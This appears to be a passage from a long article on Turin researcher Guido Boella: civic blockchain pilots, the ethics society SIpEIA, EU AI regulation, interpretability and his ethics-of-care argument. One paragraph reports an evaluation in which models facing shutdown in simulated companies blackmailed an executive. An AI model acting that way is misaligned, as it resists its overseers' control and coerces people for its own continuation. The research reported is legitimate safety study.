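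The next trials were part of CO3, a €4 million EU project that Boella coordinated from 2019. It combined the wallet with FirstLife, augmented reality, online voting and game-like rewards, and ran two pilots each in Turin, Athens and Paris. In Turin, neighbourhood centres used a virtual currency to reward volunteers. In Athens, a scheme called Grocery on Hold used a blockchain wallet to distribute food to people in need. In *Co-creating next-gen public services?*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, Boella said the technologies had worked well as long as public authorities "were willing to change their approach".

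The project's own assessment in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* was more cautious, listing resistance to change within public administrations, unequal access to digital devices, and possible mismatches between people's needs and the technology. The pandemic disrupted the pilots and limited the data on economic benefits. CORDIS gives no user numbers, so it is hard to tell how far the pilots went beyond demonstrations.

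### A trial in Collegno

Viano (2024), in *Context-based civic blockchain*, describes a later pilot in Collegno, a town of 48,000 people on the edge of Turin. Young people who volunteered with local associations received tokens from a social cooperative that ran educational services for the town. They could exchange the tokens for coupons from shops and cultural centres, and had to redeem the coupons in person. The organisers decided against a fixed number of tokens per hour because they didn't want the tokens to look like wages. After the cooperative's staff objected to the app's restrictions, the organisers also let volunteers give tokens to friends.

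About ten associations took part, along with young people aged 14 to 20, though fewer youth representatives helped with the design than planned. The town tried and failed to involve retailers in the design, a serious problem because the scheme was partly meant to bring customers to local shops. Many of the teenagers wanted to spend their tokens across the whole Turin area, not just in Collegno. Viano thought the rewards were probably too small to attract many more volunteers. Her article covers only the design and first tests, so it doesn't show how many people later used the app.

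### Whether the app needed a blockchain

The Collegno scheme could probably have run on a conventional database. One cooperative issued all the tokens and could have kept the accounts itself. Each token went out of circulation once a volunteer had spent it, and with so little money at stake there was not much reason to cheat.

In an earlier paper, *Blockchain tools for socio-economic interactions in local communities* (2022), the developers Viano, Avanzo and colleagues argue for a blockchain on the grounds that whoever owns a central server controls the data on it. With a blockchain, anybody who runs one of the network's computers can check a wallet's contents if there is a dispute. The developers add that local groups avoid the fees of large commercial platforms and keep control of their data, and that one app can serve many associations and shops.

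The point about disputes is the strongest, because it depends on the blockchain, whereas a university could avoid commercial fees and offer a single app with an ordinary server. Even so, users still have to trust the consortium of public bodies, universities and companies that runs the CommonsHood blockchain and decides who may add records to it. The developers accept that the system is not fully "trustless", but defend the arrangement because it makes the people who write to the blockchain identifiable.

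The argument is most convincing for a large group of businesses that hardly know each other. The developers intended VisitPiemonte, a regional tourism portal, for such a group. Hotels and other businesses would issue coupons and could accept each other's tokens. The developers expected about 1,500 operators to take part, but according to Viano's thesis, the project had reached only the design stage.

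A "library of things" in the Borgo Campidoglio neighbourhood of Turin started with about ten active residents, who used the CommonsHood app to lend each other household objects, each with a unique token. The developers had begun with a rental model that included deposits and reputation scores. The residents rejected deposits and penalties and relied on trust instead, so they had much less need for a system designed for strangers. Viano concludes in her thesis that the app is most relevant to communities of intermediate size and cohesion, where it can strengthen weak trust. That seems plausible, though it leaves out many of the small, close-knit groups most willing to try the app.

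### What is still running

It is unclear which of these systems are still in use in December 2026. Boella's CV described Nomotika as active in October 2023. The Università di Torino's list of his public activities includes presentations of FirstLife in Milan in July 2024 and to a Venice network that October. It also includes a grant for CommonsHood in the Garden, a scheme centred on a vegetable garden at the university that was due to end by mid-2025. The research group had studied whether to set up another spin-off company to build on its civic software and its experience of running public workshops.

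## SIpEIA and Boella's public views on AI

Boella co-founded SIpEIA, the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in 2020. In 2023, two of its members wrote in *Bioetica*, the journal of the Consulta di Bioetica, that the society's aim was a "moral coordination" that could guarantee equality and wellbeing for everyone involved.

The society held its first conference online on 3 December 2020. Sapienza University in Rome and the universities of Turin, Bologna and Calabria backed it, according to Sapienza Università di Roma's *The Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is born* (2020). No complete list of the founders seems to be public, but the six speakers at the opening session give some idea of their backgrounds. All six worked at those four universities: Maurizio Mori and Boella at Turin, Tiziana Catarci and Piergiorgio Donatelli at Sapienza, Giovanni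 Sartor at Bologna and Ines Crispini in Calabria. Mori, a bioethicist, edits *Bioetica*, and by 2023 the other five sat on its scientific committee. Bioethics seems to have shaped SIpEIA at least as much as computer science did.

Mori was probably the leading figure at the start. He gave the opening talk, on why Italy needed the society, and the closing one, on its aims. Catarci chaired the opening session, which ended with a fifteen-minute talk by Boella called "An ethics for a new world?". Boella also publicised the event by sending the programme to the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, as *Per una nuova etica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020). Five years later, he circulated the secretariat's call for papers for the next Rome conference (Boella (2025), in *Convegno SIpEIA 2026*).

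### Why AI might need a new ethics

*Per una nuova etica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2020), the programme for SIpEIA's 2020 conference, argues against the common view that only human beings are capable of moral autonomy and that AI exists to serve them. On this view, AI changes nothing fundamental in ethics, so people should apply the values they already have, with extra care because the technology is powerful.

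The organisers replied that AI will transform human abilities as well as extend them, and that ethics will have to change too. They compared this with bioethics, where, by their account, an ethics without absolutes replaced a traditional ethics "with absolutes". Ventilators show how a technology can have this effect. Once a machine could keep a patient breathing after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether the patient was dead, and they couldn't work that out from the old rule against killing.

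The programme's main example for AI is privacy, whose meaning the organisers expected to change. This is a weaker example than the ventilator case. AI makes it much easier to infer private facts from public data, but a person who objects to that may be relying on the familiar idea that some things are nobody else's business. More radically, the organisers also suggested that AI systems might themselves matter morally, either as agents that can do wrong or as "patients" that others can wrong. Applying existing values more carefully wouldn't settle that, because people would first have to decide whether those values cover programs.

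Boella later made the same comparison with reservations, in an interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, a foundation that promotes responsible innovation. He said that in medicine a doctor with a patient or a researcher in a laboratory makes the final decision, while in AI millions of programmers make it, many of whom see only a small piece of the system. He thought the printing press might be a closer parallel, since it affected every field of knowledge and led to the first copyright rules. But he said that many craftsmen could afford a press, whereas AI is moving out of reach of public research.

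### The 2023 statement on European rules

On 26 November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Italian researchers published the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. They asked the Italian government to support clear rules for large generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

Much of the signatories' case was economic. A small European firm that builds a product on someone else's model has no control over that model, so if the law regulated only the finished product, the firm would carry all the responsibility for faults it could neither see nor repair. They wanted the few large developers to bear part of that responsibility, and said experience had shown that voluntary codes of conduct were insufficient.

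SIpEIA was one of nine associations and institutions that signed. Boella did not sign personally, but Sartor did, and so did Rossana Damiano, Boella's co-author on an early paper about norms. Boella's seat on the government's AI strategy committee is unlikely to be the reason, because Rita Cucchiara also sat on it and signed. The final AI Act did include rules for general-purpose models, and they began to apply in August 2025.

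### Talks, a magazine and the Rome conference

Boella coordinates AI Aware, a University of Turin programme on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is presumably the 38-month project on public awareness of AI that the university lists among his grants from 2021. The programme included a series of talks at the Circolo dei Lettori, a cultural centre in Turin, which Boella described as very well attended. He organised another series there in autumn 2024, with evenings on sex and lies, medicine, war, elections and the tech economy.

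The online magazine magIA (short for Magazine Intelligenza Artificiale) started in May 2024, with Boella as its scientific lead. It has also published writers from outside the university. In an undated message to the Nexa list titled *Prompt. Chi parla?*, Boella announced a column by Stefano Bartezzaghi, known in Italy for writing on language and word games.

That same month Boella organised several sessions at Turin's book fair. One was about Primo Levi's story of a machine that writes poetry, and another used the war against thinking machines in *Dune* to discuss modern Luddism. A third, on 13 May, was called "The billionaires' utopia: analysis and critique of longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, and many of its supporters worry about AI causing human extinction. The university lists Boella as the session's organiser, not a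 speaker, so the title is only weak evidence of his own opinion.

SIpEIA's 2026 conference took place at Sapienza on 2 and 3 February. The keynote speakers included Francesca Rossi of IBM and Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford, who spoke on AI in defence. SIpEIA promised "human-centred perspectives" in the call for papers, although it had questioned in its first programme whether human interests should stay at the centre.

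Two months earlier, a separate body with a similar name had started in the same city. The Society for the Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence (SEPAI) held its first conference, directed by Mario De Caro and Andrea Lavazza, at Roma Tre University on 4 and 5 December 2025 (Roma Tre University's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, 2025). The conference had more than 100 speakers, including the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Shannon Vallor, and its main sponsor was the energy company Enel (Blitz Quotidiano's *Intelligenza artificiale ed etica*). Neither account mentions Boella.

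### Principles, rules and large companies

The interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti is the fullest statement of Boella's views on AI policy. Manuela Mimosa Ravasio conducted it as the first in a series on AI and responsibility. The interview is undated but is probably from late 2023 or early 2024. It seems to come after a post about an event on 21 September 2023, *Intelligenza artificiale, apprendimento e sviluppo creativo*, and Boella talks about European regulation as unfinished.

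Boella said in an interview that AI is too new for an ethics of rigid rules, so people should start from principles and let the ethics develop. But he also said that new legislation was necessary and had to be supranational.

Nobody is obliged to follow ethical principles for AI, and Tafani (2023), in *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole*, calls AI "ethics" a decoy. She argues that legal intervention threatens the business model of large monopolies, and that the monopolies' defenders present this as a threat to innovation in general. Boella himself cited a review by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch of 160 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and took it to show that most were "ethical washing", which supports Tafani's view. He had also argued, in his early work on software agents, that norms are useless without sanctions. His position is consistent if principles are for situations the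 law doesn't yet cover, but he didn't say how or when a principle should become law.

He was firmer about large companies, and didn't want them to write their own rules. His example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who toured the world promoting generative AI while offering legislators his industry's expertise. Boella said Altman's proposal that states license AI systems sounded reasonable but would shut out open-source developers, who have far less money.

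Legislators do need the companies' expertise, though. Boella admitted that they often know less than the companies and that AI changes very fast. The EU has since tried a compromise. In July 2025, it published a code of practice for general-purpose models, written by independent experts with advice from companies and others. Developers may follow the code or show compliance with the AI Act in another way, but they can't opt out of the Act. This seems to meet most of Boella's objection to self-regulation.

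His defence of open source is harder to maintain for the most capable models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall them. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, exempting developers with little money will have been a mistake. A licence required only above a high capability threshold would spare most open-source projects.

### Extinction and present harms

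Boella told the foundation that large companies shape the public discussion of AI to suit themselves, and that talk of a "great danger" hides existing risks. As his clearest example, he quoted an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asks whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". He attributed the words to Elon Musk.

The institute issued the letter, and Musk was one of its signatories. Magni (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, fra paure infondate e veri rischi*, described it at the time as a letter from Musk, Steve Wozniak and about a thousand others. The error matters because Boella's argument depends on who issued the letter. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, leading academic researchers who later also signed the statement that SIpEIA supported. The letter also called for a six-month pause in training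 more powerful systems, which would be an odd request from companies trying to sell them. Boella could fairly answer that Musk was setting up his own AI company at the time.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The 10,800 participants were in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against Boella's claim as it applies to the public. It provides little evidence about lobbying, where ministers have limited time and a company may gain by filling it with distant dangers.

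A warning that benefits a company can still be correct. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies and gave them control of email accounts. In one test, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result falls far short of showing that AI could cause extinction. But the researchers published their code, so readers who distrust Anthropic, as Boella might, can run the test themselves.

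SIpEIA's 2023 statement lists bias, errors and disinformation as risks, along with "existential risks" to democracy, science and work.

### Whether AI has to be opaque

In the interview Boella called AI's opacity structural, meaning that no technical advance will remove it. He pointed to training data too vast for anyone to examine, companies that use intellectual property law to hide how they work, and networks too big to study. But legislators could address the secrecy, and investigating how a finished model works doesn't require reading all its training data, so his claim depends mainly on the networks being too big to study. He was less certain about the networks when discussing medicine, saying only that we don't know whether a purely technical solution exists.

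He developed the argument in a chapter of Ludovica Marinucci's *Spiegabilità e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), an earlier version of which had appeared in magIA. The argument starts from chaotic systems such as the weather, in which a tiny initial difference leads to a completely different outcome. People have had limited success predicting such systems with simplified laws. Deep learning, which trains large layered networks on examples, can do better. Boella's main example is GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather program that forecasts ten days ahead in under a minute. It beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures, though nobody had programmed the laws of physics into it.

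He then applies this to language. Human texts have similar patterns at every scale, from the sentence to the whole document, and words influence other words far away in the text. Grammars and simple word statistics miss much of this, but large language models reproduce it. Boella concludes that such a model is about as complex as language itself. Looking inside it won't reveal a short list of rules, because no such list describes language either. In his view, getting better predictions means giving up an understanding of how the machine makes them.

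GraphCast depends on physics more than this suggests, because it learned from a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists produced by combining observations with a conventional physical model.

The larger difficulty is that a useful explanation can be simpler than the thing it explains. A forecaster can say that it rained because a cold front arrived, without accounting for every droplet. Researchers have started to find explanations of this sort inside language models. Boella knew of Anthropic's work from 2024, which identified patterns of activity in its model Claude that correspond to particular concepts, but he doubted that anyone could extend it to a whole model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced some of the steps between a question and its answer. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing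 Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced Texas with California inside the network, the answer became "Sacramento", which confirmed their explanation that the model was using the state to find the capital. However, their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so Boella may still be right to doubt that a whole model can be explained.

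People who rely on AI seldom need a complete explanation of it. In another chapter of the same volume, Fabio Fossa, Giacomo Zanotti and Stefano Canali argue that patients, doctors and technicians need different explanations of the same medical system. A radiologist might want to know whether a program's result was based on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan, which is a much narrower question than how the whole network works.

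Testing can also help when a model's internal workings can't be explained. In the book of abstracts for SIpEIA's 2026 conference, Turin psychologists Arianna Boldi, Ilaria Gabbatore and Francesca Marina Bosco reported a pilot study in which a language model scored people's communication skills using an established clinical test. The model mostly agreed with expert scorers on straightforward remarks but differed from them when the scorer had to infer an unstated meaning. A clinic could use that result to decide which scores a person should check.

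### From neural networks to ethics

In his own talk at the 2026 conference, Boella drew a moral conclusion from the same material. He used the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Boella argued that deep learning resembles it because a network learns from examples rather than from given rules. To him, deep learning's success with weather, biology and language suggests that thinking, including moral and legal thinking, may depend less on universal rules than on sensitivity to particular cases. He connected this with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's ethics of care, which starts from relationships and context. He contrasted it with Kant's ethics of duty and with utilitarianism, both of which judge every case by one general principle.

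Boella's step from networks to morality has several weak points. One is in his opening remarks, where he observed that every age has used its leading technology as a model of the mind, from the mechanical automata of Descartes's time to the rule-following computers of the twentieth century. He wrote in his chapter for Marinucci's volume that the rule-based approach had led research on language astray for decades, which is a reason to be wary of comparing the mind to networks too.

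Networks are also less attentive to particulars than he implies. A trained network applies the same function *f*, with the same weights, to every case it meets. In a typical setup, training chooses those weights to make the average error over *n* examples as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ L(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is the right answer and L measures how wrong the network was. Because this is an average, rare cases have little effect on it. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 patients have the common form of a disease and 10 have a rare one. A network that diagnoses every common case correctly and every rare case wrongly is right 99% of the time, but someone who practised the ethics of care would notice the 10 patients it misdiagnosed. Boella described this problem with rare cases to the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, saying that medical data contain many records of white patients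 and few of minorities.

Even if people make moral judgements the way a network makes predictions, it doesn't follow that they should. Nobody can check a moral judgement the way meteorologists check a forecast against the next day's weather, and a network that learns from people's past judgements will learn their prejudices too. To tell the prejudices from the insights, somebody has to give reasons, and reasons tend to be general. A judge who says that one defendant deserves a harsher sentence than the last has to name a difference between them, and must then treat the next person with that feature the same way.

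Boella extended the argument to law, where he called universality a Western ideal and said that Arabic and Eastern traditions have long put more weight on context and relationships. This contrast is oversimplified, since the Legalist thinkers of ancient China wanted uniform published laws and English common law developed case by case. Another drawback of context-sensitive law is that it can be hard to predict. In Boella's work with van der Torre, agents can decide whether to comply because they can predict what the normative system will treat as a violation. Citizens would find this much harder if judges relied on tacit knowledge that they couldn't put into words.

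A more modest version of his argument is defensible. Language models show that a system can become very skilled at something as subtle as conversation without anyone writing the rules down. This casts doubt on an assumption philosophers have sometimes made, that anyone who judges well must be following rules, perhaps without realising it. It also makes it more plausible that a wise person's moral judgement works in a similar way, and that no list of principles would fully capture it. Boella's abstract is cautious enough to allow this reading, since he calls deep learning a "metaphor" for moral reasoning. But the case for the ethics of care has to rest on what people owe one another. Gilligan made hers decades before deep learning, by listening to people talk about moral choices.
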